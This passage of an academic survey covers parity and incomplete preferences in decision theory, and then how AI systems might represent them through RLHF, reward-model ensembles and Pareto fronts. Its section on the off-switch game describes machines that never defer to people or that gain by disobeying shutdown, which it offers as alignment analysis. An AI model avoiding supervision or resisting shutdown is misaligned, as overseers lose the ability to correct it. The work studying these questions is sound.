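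### Sets of utility functions

The usual way to add this information is to replace a complete ordering with a *utility function*, which gives each option a number. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences over gambles meet certain conditions, some utility function fits them. Apart from completeness, the most important condition here is *Independence*, which requires that if you prefer x to y, you also prefer a gamble with x as one of its prizes to the same gamble with y in its place.

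If each permissible ordering is replaced with a utility function, the definitions of the value relations also apply to gambles. One gamble is better than another if every permissible function gives it a higher expected utility. Two gambles are on a par if one permissible function ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher.

For the safari, the course and the cruise, the weightings already supply the functions. If wildlife has weight *w*, the safari scores 10*w*, the course 10(1 − *w*) and the cruise 4. The toss between the safari and the course scores 5*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5, whatever *w* is, so it is better than the cruise. A partial order that leaves the three trips unranked is not enough to show this.

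Representing a preference ordering with gaps takes more than one utility function. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) recounts that Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness is too strong an assumption, and studied preferences that keep the other axioms of expected utility theory. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences, given a suitable continuity condition. A person with these preferences weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes her as reserving judgment when two of the functions conflict. If the set contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility theory.

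The theorem does not specify what the functions represent. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) treats them as candidates for the person's preferences that she herself finds plausible, which is close to treating them as hypotheses. The theorem also does not identify a unique set. If two functions both rank x above y, their average does too, so adding the average to the set changes no comparison. Betterness among gambles, like betterness among trips, therefore does not determine K. For instance, it does not show whether compromise weightings are permissible.

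### Two boxes and a bonus

In 2010 Caspar Hare published a puzzle about gambles between unranked prizes. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) presents roughly this version, with holidays as the prizes. An agency has a ticket to Australia and a ticket to South Africa, and tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets each ticket. It then adds $100 to one of the boxes. A traveller who has not seen how the coin landed may take either box.

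| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus box | Australia + $100 | South Africa + $100 |
| Plain box | South Africa | Australia |

Suppose Dora's utility function gives Australia 10 and South Africa 6, Ana's gives them 6 and 10, and the $100 adds 1 on both. The bonus box then has an expected utility of 9 on each function, since (11 + 7)/2 = 9, and the plain box has 8. If these are the permissible functions, the bonus box is better. Yet its contents are on a par with those of the plain box however the coin fell. After heads, for example, the contents of the bonus box have a utility of 11 on Dora's function and 7 on Ana's, while those of the plain box have 6 and 10.

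Hare argues that the traveller ought to take the bonus box. The $100 is a reason to take it, and she has no reason to take the plain box, because each box is equally likely to contain either trip. He also imagines a third box that always holds the same trip as the plain box, plus the $100. The third box is better than the plain box however the coin lands. It differs from the bonus box only in which trip goes with heads and which with tails, and the traveller does not care about that.

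The opposing argument is that she already knows that, however the coin fell, she would be comparing two trips on a par if she could see inside, and could reasonably take either. It seems odd that being unable to see inside should take away this permission. Schoenfield holds that if only value matters, someone who is certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other may choose either. She thinks a stricter rule would require something beyond the value that the person cares about.

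Doody replies that some forms of expected utility theory break a rule like Schoenfield's even when preferences are complete. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would leave an open box containing a thousand. Taking both boxes is certain to earn you a thousand more than taking only the closed one. Evidential decision theory still recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Doody thinks this theory is probably wrong, so the example shows only that Schoenfield's rule is open to dispute.

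Rabinowicz replies more directly in *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, his chapter in the book edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He considers a principle he calls *Complementary Dominance*, on which one action is not better than another if its outcome is not better in any state of the world. To guarantee this, K would have to contain a single ordering that does not favour the first action overall whenever each state has some permissible ordering that does not favour that action's outcome. This is a strange condition, because the orderings can differ from state to state. To defend the plain box, a traveller needs Ana's ranking for heads and Dora's for tails, and no permissible ranking supports her in both. The defence of the cruise was inconsistent in the same way.

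Rabinowicz also shows that the case for the bonus box does not depend on exact utilities. Suppose the ordering, from best to worst, is Australia + $100, Australia, South Africa + $100, South Africa. After heads, the bonus box holds Australia + $100 and the plain box holds South Africa. After tails, the plain box holds Australia and the bonus box holds South Africa + $100. The plain box is then better, but only by the distance from second place to third, which is part of the distance from first to fourth. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the bonus box has the stronger support. The same is true in every complete ordering that ranks each trip with its bonus above the trip without it.

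The result depends on the chances being equal or nearly equal. If heads has probability *p*, the bonus box leads by 8*p* − 3 on Dora's function and by 5 − 8*p* on Ana's. Both leads are positive only when *p* is between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside this range, the boxes are on a par. At either limit, they are level on one of the functions.

### Paying for the bonus box

Another of Doody's cases counts against requiring people to maximise expected utility on every permissible function. Suppose the traveller can pay $10 for the bonus box or roll a die for free. If the die shows a one, she gets the plain box, and otherwise she gets the bonus box. If small sums add utility in proportion to their size, paying has an expected utility of 8.9 and rolling has about 8.83, so she ought to pay.

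But rolling the die can never turn out worse than paying. Five times in six, she gets the same trip as if she had paid and keeps her $10. Once in six, she gets a trip on a par with that one. Doody thinks it must be permissible to choose an option that cannot turn out worse and will probably turn out better.

This is harder to answer than the original puzzle, because there is now a reason to choose the option that the theory forbids. However, the one case in six is more harmful than it looks. In that case the traveller gives up $90 to exchange one trip for the other without knowing which trip she will get. The exchange is as likely to go against her priorities as with them, so nothing makes up for the $90. On average this costs her $15, and she saves only about $8.33 on the fee. The loss doesn't show up when outcomes are compared one at a time, because $90 is too little to make either trip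 better than the other.

Doody does not claim to have a better theory. A view that requires the bonus box in the first case but allows the die in the second has an odd consequence. The plain box could become permissible if it came with a lottery ticket that had a tiny chance of winning a million dollars, but not if it came with an extra dollar, even if the traveller would rather have the dollar than the ticket.

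### Gaps and incomparable outcomes

Carl does not rank the two countries, so whichever way the coin fell, he would have no preference between the contents of the boxes. If he is also permitted to have no preference between the boxes themselves, the bonus box is not better after all, because it is not true that everyone ought to prefer it.

Rabinowicz replies with a condition he calls *well-roundedness*, which says that if it is permissible to fill the gaps in an ordering, the ordering must be exactly what some set of its permissible completions have in common. Carl's ordering is then that of someone neutral between the permissible ways of ranking the countries. All of these rankings put the bonus box first, so Carl must too.

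Well-roundedness suits someone who is torn between several reasonable weightings. It is less obvious for someone who refuses to weigh wildlife against food, since she may not care about agreement among people who do. But Independence leads to the same conclusion if she cares only about the chances of each trip. She prefers each trip with the bonus to the same trip without it, so adding the bonus to one prize of the plain gamble improves it for her, and adding it to the other prize improves it again.

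Well-roundedness does not help if a gap is required. Adapting an example from Bales, Cohen and Handfield, Rabinowicz imagines that either his mother or his father will die in great pain. He ought to prefer that either death be slightly less painful, but arguably he ought neither to prefer one parent's death to the other's nor to be indifferent between them. Suppose that under one action, his mother dies if a coin lands heads and his father dies if it lands tails. A second action reverses this. However the coin lands, the two actions' outcomes are incomparable, so the actions seem incomparable too. But they also seem equally good, because they differ only in which side of the coin goes with which death.

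Rabinowicz finds both principles compelling and does not know how to resolve the conflict. The second principle seems safer, because the labels on the coin don't seem to matter before the toss. If required gaps are as rare as they seemed earlier, the paradox affects few choices.

### Marbles and matchsticks

In the two-box puzzle, one possible prize in the bonus box is better than one possible prize in the plain box. Australia with $100 is better than Australia without it, though the two prizes result from different outcomes of the coin toss. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) presents a harder problem, in which neither prize of the better gamble is better than the alternative.

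His main character, Mira, collects marbles and matchsticks and cannot always say how many marbles a given number of matchsticks is worth. Suppose that the permissible weights on marbles run from 0.2 to 0.8, that the weight on matchsticks is one minus the weight on marbles, and that each extra item counts as much as the last. Mira can either take one marble and one matchstick for certain, or toss a coin to win four marbles or four matchsticks.

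| Weight on marbles | Four marbles | Four matchsticks | Coin toss | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |

The coin toss is worth 2 on every weighting and one of each is worth 1, so the toss is better. But four marbles are on a par with one of each, and so are four matchsticks. This breaks a principle that Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*: one gamble is better than another only if some prize of the first is better than some prize of the second. (A certain prize counts as a gamble with one prize.)

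Negative Dominance is very plausible. Mira will get only one of the coin toss's prizes, and neither is better than what she could have had for certain. Lederman argues that it would also be strange if she were stuck when choosing among three options (one marble and one matchstick, four marbles, or four matchsticks) but had an easy choice once a coin toss between the last two replaced them.

One answer is that Levi's rule already forbids choosing one of each in the three-way choice, because that option, like the cruise, never comes first. Lederman finds this implausible, because Mira may choose one of each when only one of the other two options is available. But the same objection applies to the cruise, where it did not seem decisive.

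### Negative Dominance or Independence

Giving up sets of utility functions would not be enough to save Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence and the modest assumption that, when only one kind of item is at stake, a gamble is as good as its average result. In his proof, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles if a coin lands heads, and gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks if it lands tails. She prefers neither result to what she has.

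1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is as good as what she has. So is an even chance of winning or losing four marbles.
2. By Independence, a single game with these four results, all equally likely, is also as good as what she has.
3. Improve two of the results. When she loses four matchsticks, give her four marbles as well, and when she loses four marbles, give her four matchsticks as well. The game is now better than what she has.
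4. Two of the four results now give her four marbles, one with no change in matchsticks and one with a loss of four. An even chance of these is as good as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks for certain. Similarly, the other two results together are as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
5. By Independence again, the improved game is as good as the heads-or-tails game. So the heads-or-tails game is better than what she has, contrary to Negative Dominance.

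Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that the conflict arises whenever the permissible exchange rates between two goods lie between two different positive limits, as they do when the weights run from 0.2 to 0.8. It can also arise if Mira cares less about each extra marble or is averse to risk. The result covers only incomplete orderings whose options are rich enough that two bundles, each unranked against a third, can average out to one that is better or worse than the third.

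Lederman also constructs a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops Independence. On this theory, a gamble is as good as its average if Mira ranks all its prizes against each other, where a tie counts as a ranking. For example, an even chance of gaining four of each item or losing two of each is as good as gaining one of each. The heads-or-tails game has the same average, but Mira does not rank its two prizes against each other, so the theory does not make it better than what she has.

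The theory also includes *Stochastic Dominance*. One gamble is better than another if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize a higher chance. As Ralf Bader pointed out, the bonus box passes this test against the plain box. The main approaches therefore give different combinations of answers:

| Approach | Must one take the bonus box? | Must Mira take the coin toss over one of each? |
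|---|---|---|
| Higher expected utility on every permissible function | yes | yes |
| Lederman's theory without Independence | yes | no |
| Schoenfield's rule | no | no |

Lederman gives a further reason to reject rules like Schoenfield's. Suppose that in one game Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, while in another she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two games' results are on a par, so these rules allow her to choose either game. But the first game is worth nothing on average, while the second is worth one marble, and neither game by itself involves a trade-off between marbles and matchsticks.

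Lederman is undecided between Independence and Negative Dominance. People who reject Independence usually do so because they think it can be rational to avoid risk, but his theory requires even risk-neutral people to violate it. If Mira keeps Independence, she must prefer the game to what she has without preferring either prize to what she has. She then seems to value something about the game as a whole. Lederman could accept this more easily if "better" were complete but vague, since it might then be definite that the game is better but indefinite which prize is.

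A defender of K can give a similar explanation without appealing to vagueness. In the choice between the coin toss and one of each, four marbles are worth more than one of each if the weight on marbles is above 0.25, and four matchsticks are worth more if that weight is below 0.75. Every permissible weighting therefore ranks at least one of the prizes above one of each, and the weightings disagree only about which. Someone who has adopted a weighting prefers the toss because they prefer at least one of its prizes to one of each. Mira has not adopted a weighting, so the explanation applies to her only if her gaps are well-rounded or she accepts Independence.

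### The dominance argument against incompleteness

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue that no lives or outcomes are unranked in the first place. They call two things incomparable whenever neither is better and they are not equally good, so their argument also applies to parity. Besides Negative Dominance, it has four premises:

- *Personal Good*: suppose everyone has the same chance of existing in two gambles. If the first gives each person at least as high a chance of a life at least as good as any given life, and gives someone a higher chance, it is better overall.
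- *Incomparability Transmission*: if two lives are unranked, then two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives one person leads are also unranked.
- *Small Improvements*: if an outcome is unranked against two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for one person and leave it unranked against both.
- *Richness*: the range of outcomes and gambles we are comparing includes the ones in the example.

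Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are unranked, and a coin toss will determine which careers Lena and Tom have.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Lena artist, Tom banker | Lena banker, Tom artist |
| Second gamble | Lena artist with $1,000 more, Tom artist | both bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career in both gambles, but in the second Lena gets $1,000 more if she becomes an artist. Personal Good implies that the second gamble is better. The other premises imply that neither two artists nor two bankers is better than one of each, even if Lena gets a small enough improvement. Negative Dominance then implies that the second gamble is not better. If all the premises are true, the two lives cannot be unranked. Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to outcomes in which different people exist and to distributions of welfare across whole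 populations.

A defender of K can reject Negative Dominance. Suppose one permissible function gives an artist's life 10 and a banker's 6, and the other gives them 6 and 10. Suppose also that the $1,000 adds 1 and that we add up the two people's utilities. The first gamble gives a total of 16 on both functions, however the coin falls. The second gives 21 or 12 on one function and 13 or 20 on the other. The second gamble is better because it averages 16.5 on both functions.

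Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing Negative Dominance with a weaker principle. One gamble is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. They think this will appeal most to people who believe incompleteness is vagueness, but it works just as well with permissible orderings. People who rank the artist's life at least as high as the banker's will rank two artists, with Lena's $1,000, above one of each, and people who rank the banker's life higher will rank two bankers above one of each.

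Someone who follows Schoenfield about the boxes cannot give this reply, because Schoenfield's rule commits them to Negative Dominance. They would have to reject another premise, probably Personal Good. Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good because it ignores how equal people's lives turn out to be. But concern for equality gives no reason to object to the second gamble, in which Lena and Tom end up with almost the same life.

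Negative Dominance and Personal Good can also conflict when every outcome is ranked. Tarsney and colleagues describe two gambles with no upper limit on how many people might exist. In the first, each possible person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if she exists, but bad lives are certain to outnumber good ones by one. In the second, the chance is one third, but good lives are certain to outnumber bad ones by one. Personal Good favours the first gamble. If we value outcomes by their total welfare, Negative Dominance implies that the first is not better. So at least one of the two principles has exceptions, whether or not any lives are on a par. Their weaker principle conflicts with Personal Good here too, so a defender of K who adopts it must still limit either that principle or Personal Good when populations have no upper bound.

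## A set of orderings as the target for an AI system's values

Suppose a developer is building an AI system to choose holidays for other people. The system needs some representation of what makes one trip better than another. Here are four candidates:

| Target | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One utility function | how any two trips or gambles compare | parity and gaps |
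| One partial order | which trips are better than which | why the other pairs are unranked, and which trips may come first |
| A set of complete orderings | the first seven of Rabinowicz's fifteen relations, and connections between preferences | gaps |
| A set that may include orderings with gaps | all fifteen relations, and connections between preferences | how much each ordering should count |

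To rank gambles, the system would need utility functions in place of the orderings in the last two rows.

A set of orderings can be simple to write down. If only wildlife and food matter, a single utility function needs one number, such as a wildlife weight of 0.4, and a set needs two, such as a range from 0.3 to 0.5. Working out which trips are better is also easy. When the totals are weighted sums, one trip's lead over another changes steadily with the weight, so a trip that is ahead at both ends of the range is ahead everywhere in between.

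But the two ends do not always show which trips may come first. Keep the original scores for Australia and South Africa, and add a trip to Chile that scores 5.65 for both wildlife and food:

| Wildlife weight | Australia | South Africa | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.65 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.65 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.65 |

A system that stored only the orderings at 0.3 and 0.5 would correctly find that no trip is better than another. But it would wrongly rule out ranking Chile first, even though Chile comes first at 0.4.

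Orderings that leave some options unranked may not be worth adding to the set. If someone doesn't rank two trips but would be permitted to, Rabinowicz's condition of well-roundedness implies that some permissible complete ordering ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. The trips are then already on a par, so leaving her ordering out doesn't change which trips are better. Her ordering can make a difference only if nobody is permitted to fill its gaps, or if the condition fails, as it might for someone who refuses to weigh wildlife against food.

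The larger costs lie in finding out which orderings belong in the set, and in acting on a set whose members disagree.

### Goodman and Chang on current design

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning has no way to represent parity. In supervised learning, a program adjusts itself to reduce a single number that measures its errors. In reinforcement learning, it learns which actions bring the most reward, which is also a single number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so neither method can represent parity as a fourth relation.

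Goodman concludes that if parity exists, we should reject Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. He also rejects Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should start out uncertain about what people value and learn it by watching their choices. If people create reasons by committing to an option, as Chang thinks, their earlier choices cannot reveal those reasons.

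This is a good argument against using one reward function, but not against machine learning in general. Two reward functions can disagree about a pair of trips even though each gives every trip a single number. Even if nobody can predict which trip Dora will commit to, a machine might still learn that both are open to her.

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such algorithms, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three plausible conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman infers that some conceptions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one. But the incompatibility shows only a trade-off, and one definition could still be better than the others for hiring, just as one trip can be better overall despite its worse food.

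Chang concludes in *Human in the Loop!* that if machines are to share our values and make choices for us, they should recognise hard choices, by which she means choices between options on a par, and bring in a person. She thinks a machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain, when the options are incomparable or when a relevant word is vague, but that when options are on a par, how they compare never makes a coin toss permissible.

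Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang described two mistakes in AI design. One is to apply the Trichotomy Thesis to trade-offs. The other is to replace values with measurable stand-ins, as when a hiring program looks for people who resemble the existing staff. A set of orderings addresses only the first mistake, because if every ordering relies on the same bad stand-in, they will all rank the wrong candidate first.

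Forcing a ranking may do harm even when either option is acceptable. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, the interviewer objects that the harm is small in such cases. Chang answers with the example of parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these need be a bad choice, but the child ends up living the parents' version of her life. This seems right, though it adds something to Rabinowicz's model. The model implies that a preference for Australia is no mistake, but not that a machine may act on that preference when it books a trip for Ana, who prefers South Africa.

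Wang accepts that there is a problem but has four complaints about how Goodman and Chang present it:

- Chang does not say what sort of AI she means, and Goodman covers only supervised and reinforcement learning. Neither discusses large language models, which can say that a choice is hard and explain why.
- Chang does not explain why machines need to find the same choices hard as we do. Ordinary software has made decisions for us for decades without doing so.
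- She defines hard choices by the reasons an agent responds to, and no current AI system responds to reasons.
- Neither of them makes a constructive proposal.

The complaint about reasons does not affect the use of Rabinowicz's model here, because a machine can record which preferences are reasonable for people without responding to reasons itself. The last complaint is becoming less fair to Chang. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which she and a team of engineers and philosophers are building simplified models that flag hard choices. When a model flags a hard choice in recruitment, for example, a hiring committee would say which values matter most, and its answer would also shape the algorithm's later decisions. The description covers the project's plans but reports no results.

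Wang's most convincing reason why machines should recognise hard choices is that many plans for aligning AI with human values need exact weights, which may not exist. Even if all experts on ethics agreed about everything, they might agree that several weightings of efficiency and fairness are permissible. A machine with one weighting would then disagree with all of them about which choices are hard. He adds that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, but this reason is weaker because people might get used to such agents.

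*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) was an earlier attempt to bring Chang's theory into AI design. It treats the problem as one of vagueness, an explanation Chang rejects.

### What forced choices hide

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. In the standard method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program fits a reward *r* to these choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula:

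probability of choosing the first answer = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the rewards are the same. The method has many variants, but according to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), they all aim to reduce the comparisons to a single reward.

Suppose people split evenly between the plain trips to Australia and South Africa. The formula then gives the trips equal rewards. If a $100 bonus raises the reward for Australia at all, the fitted reward ranks Australia with the bonus above South Africa. This ranking contradicts a premise of the small-improvement argument, and it arises because nobody could answer "neither".

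One person's choices can mislead in the same way. Wang points out that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it only after long thought. The record of her choice is the same in all three cases. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) questions the standard method because one person's judgements may come from several conflicting values. *DPO Unchained* (2025) notes that some pairs may be incomparable to the person judging them.

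Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what such a person looks like to a machine. She judges options by two utilities, and neither option is better for her if the utilities conflict. When she has to choose anyway, she weights the utilities and picks the higher total. Her weight varies a little from one occasion to the next, around an average *t*. A number *s*, the strength, measures how steady it is. If x leads y by *d*₁ on the first utility and by *d*₂ on the second, then for large *s*

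probability of choosing x ≈ Φ( (*t* *d*₁ + (1 − *t*) *d*₂) / (τ |*d*₁ − *d*₂|) ), where τ = √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*s*)

and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Suppose x is ahead by 1 on the first utility and behind by 0.9 on the second, her average weight is 0.5, and the strength is 100. The calculation goes like this:

1. The average lead of x is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = 0.05.
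2. The weight typically varies by √(0.25/100) = 0.05.
3. The lead therefore typically varies by 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095.
4. The probability of choosing x is about Φ(0.05/0.095) = Φ(0.53), or 70 per cent.

A rational person with two utilities might choose x 70 per cent of the time and y the other 30 per cent. Someone with a single utility that puts x ahead by 0.05, and who makes random errors with a spread of 0.095, would choose x just as often. A machine therefore cannot tell these two people apart from their choices between x and y alone.

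With more pairs, it sometimes can. Let x+ be x with an extra 0.1 on both utilities:

| Choice | Two utilities and a wavering weight | One utility and constant errors |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 70% | 70% |
| x+ over y | 94% | 94% |
| x+ over x | 100% | 85% |

The person with two utilities never chooses x over x+, because x+ scores higher on every weighting. Benavoli and colleagues note that the apparent errors in their formula grow when the utilities conflict. A program that assumes the same error rate for every pair won't detect this pattern, though a more flexible one could. But someone with one utility who finds dissimilar things harder to compare would produce the same pattern, so forced choices can show that a comparison is difficult, but not that opposite preferences are permissible.

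They can also miss parity altogether. If Dora always gives wildlife a weight of 0.5, she chooses Australia every time, and a machine that learns only from her will treat Australia as better. But her consistency reflects the weight she gives wildlife and isn't evidence that Ana is making a mistake.

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares people with AI models on choices between two values in each of ten scenarios, and checks whether the choice stays the same when the order of the options changes. It treats people who switch as nearly indifferent, but this interpretation could easily be wrong, because people who find the values on a par might also switch. In the scenarios where leading AI models favoured the same value, the majorities among people who did not switch ranged from 52 to 74 per cent, while the corresponding shares for the models were 87 to 99 per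 cent.

The models therefore answered much more uniformly than the public. This does not show that the models were mistaken, since each person might have been as consistent as they were. But if both answers are permissible and most people rely on similar models, many people will get the same answer to a question on which they could reasonably have differed.

### When a machine should ask

Benavoli and colleagues also study the effect of forced choices on how readily a machine accepts supervision. They build on a game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a machine has found a new action, x, that could replace the existing plan, o. It can carry out x, keep o, or defer to a person, who then allows x or switches the machine off and keeps o. The machine tries to maximize the person's utility, which it learns from her choices.

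Whether deferring is a good option depends on how reliable the person is and how much the machine knows:

| Person | Machine | Deferring, if she has one utility | Deferring, if she has several and may call options incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational | certain | at least as good as the alternatives | never dominated |
| rational | uncertain | always optimal | never dominated |
| makes random errors | certain | never optimal | always dominated |
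| makes random errors | uncertain | depends on the case | depends on the case |

"Certain" means that the machine knows her utilities exactly. An option is dominated if another is better by the rule for comparing several utilities.

Two small examples illustrate the one-utility column. Suppose first that x is equally likely to be 2 better or 2 worse than o. Acting at once gains nothing on average, but deferring gains 1 on average because a rational person will allow x only when it is better. Suppose instead that x is certain to be better by 0.05, but the person chooses it only 70 per cent of the time. Deferring then gains 0.035 on average and acting at once gains 0.05, so the machine should not ask.

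A rational person with two utilities belongs in the first row of the table, but being forced to choose between options she finds incomparable makes her look like someone in the third row. A machine that is certain about her utility will then never defer to her. If she can say that the options are incomparable, she stays in the first row, and deferring is no longer dominated.

"Never dominated" means only that the machine has no decisive reason against asking. It may still have no reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues say that the results hold when one action is strictly better than the other, and that otherwise the machine remains undecided and does nothing.

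Outside those cases, deferring to the person can even be worse than acting without asking. Suppose x will change her two utilities either by +3 and −1 or by −1 and +3, and the machine considers both equally likely. If, as they assume, she keeps o unless x is better, she would refuse x either way. But x raises each utility by 1 on average, so a machine that compares expected utilities should carry it out without asking her. This case has the same structure as the puzzle of the two boxes. A developer who wants the machine to ask in such cases has to add a further rule.

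Benavoli and colleagues' results also depend on the assumptions that the right goal is to maximise people's utilities, that the machine maximises expected utility, and that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the basic game, there is no penalty for asking. If there is one, a machine that is certain never defers, even to a rational person. The machine and the person must also have the same beliefs about the world, and they acknowledge that the guarantees fail if these beliefs differ.

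They call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because it forces people to choose. The theorem supports a narrower criticism, that forced choices are guaranteed to make the machine avoid supervision only if it also ignores its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility, machines that used only a best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, whereas machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Tracking uncertainty would therefore help even if the questions stayed the same.

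Benavoli and colleagues treat obeying a shutdown command differently from other choices. If obeying added only a fixed amount of utility, a machine with enough tasks to finish could still do better by disobeying. They therefore rank actions first by obedience to the command and then by usefulness. If every ordering in a set follows this rule, obeying is better than disobeying, even if the orderings disagree about other choices, such as holidays.

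### Better questions

The simplest remedy for forced choices is to let people keep both options. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated person who has two utilities. From 100 of her choices among 60 options, their program recovered both utilities but could not determine their scale, because any transformation that preserved the order fitted equally well. It therefore learned two complete orderings, as the third target in the opening table requires.

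Real people's answers are harder to interpret. An answer of "both" might mean that the options are equally good, that the person can't tell them apart, or that her values conflict. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents could reliably use a separate answer for incommensurable options. He also worries that relying on a few trained experts would be undemocratic.

Respondents may not need the concept. Suppose a traveller keeps both plain trips, Australia and South Africa, as options, and $100 is just enough for her to notice that a trip has improved. If her only problem is that she can't detect small differences, adding two $100 bonuses to Australia must be enough for her to prefer it. Australia must have been behind by less than one bonus, or she would have noticed, so two bonuses put it noticeably ahead. If she is still undecided after nine, there must be some other reason. The test assumes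 that each bonus adds the same amount and that her ability to detect differences does not change. It also doesn't rule out that she knows too little about South Africa.

Even an ideal version of this test would describe only her own attitudes, not which attitudes are permissible. Carl has a gap between the trips whether or not Ana and Dora are right to prefer one. To learn about K, we also have to ask people which preferences they would regard as mistaken. Gert's distinction between preferences and valuations suggests asking whether someone who knew both trips would be making a mistake to prefer the other one. Dora, who always chooses Australia, could answer no. Such answers can be wrong, and developers have far fewer of them than of ordinary choices, but they are about which preferences are permissible.

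Some researchers would rather not use preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, sets out the assumptions behind preference-based alignment and describes alternatives. According to Wang, they propose aligning a system with norms suited to its role, and treat incommensurability as a form of bounded rationality. He objects that the norms for a role can themselves leave options incommensurable. A travel agent's norms clearly can, since the agent should both save clients money and find them memorable trips. Changing the source of the values may be a good idea, but we still have to choose between a single ordering and a set of orderings.

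### Weighted sums, Pareto fronts and unanimity

Wang considers two ways AI systems usually handle several objectives. The first is a weighted sum. The software that plans a self-driving car's path may combine safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use into a single score. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well, and nobody claims that the result is the correct ethical judgement about risk. A weighted sum always ranks one option above the other or ties them, so it cannot represent parity.

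The other way is Pareto optimisation, which produces a list of options called the *Pareto front*. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used it to study rules about how far a donated liver should travel. They simulated hundreds of policies, identified those on the front, and left the choice among them to policymakers. The front does not separate equal options from incommensurable ones, and Wang adds that it can include options that are very far apart in value, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

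A system that must act also has to choose an option from the front. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that it can do so only by using implicit weights, breaking ties arbitrarily, or asking people each time, which is impractical at scale. Using weights is less objectionable when the system has a set of permissible orderings, because it can choose with one permissible weighting and record that others were available, without treating its weights as the only correct ones.

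Wang's own proposal starts from Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of permissible orderings to jurors. An AI agent would contain several reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights, and it would prefer one option to another only if all of them did. With wildlife weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and a bonus that adds 0.1 to a trip's total, two such models would give these results:

| Pair | Model with weight 0.3 | Model with weight 0.5 | Verdict |
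|---|---|---|---|
| Australia + $100 and Australia | Australia + $100 | Australia + $100 | the first is better |
| Australia and South Africa | South Africa | Australia | hard choice |
| Australia + $100 and South Africa | South Africa | Australia + $100 | hard choice |
| Two identical tickets to Australia | tie | tie | equally good |

The proposal is consistent with the small-improvement argument. It resembles robust optimisation, which looks for choices that do well across a range of possible weights. But robust optimisation assumes that one weighting is correct and we don't know which, whereas here several are permissible. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual exploration and does not test whether it is feasible. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

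Each reward model gives every option a number, so each produces a complete ordering. An ensemble of them can therefore represent parity, but it cannot represent a gap, where two options are left unranked, let alone a required gap. This is not a problem for Wang, who calls two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equal. It would matter to someone who thinks that Sophie must not rank her children. Each model would give the children's survival separate scores, which would either tie or differ, and disagreement among the models would, on that view, wrongly imply that she may prefer either child.

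To include Carl, the ensemble would need a member that can abstain. That member could contain two reward models and rank a pair only when both models rank it the same way. The ensemble could represent a required gap between two options only if every member abstained on that pair. This is possible, but the developer would have to build a collection of small ensembles. If required gaps are rare and most other gaps are well-rounded, the extra work would seldom change a verdict about which option is better.

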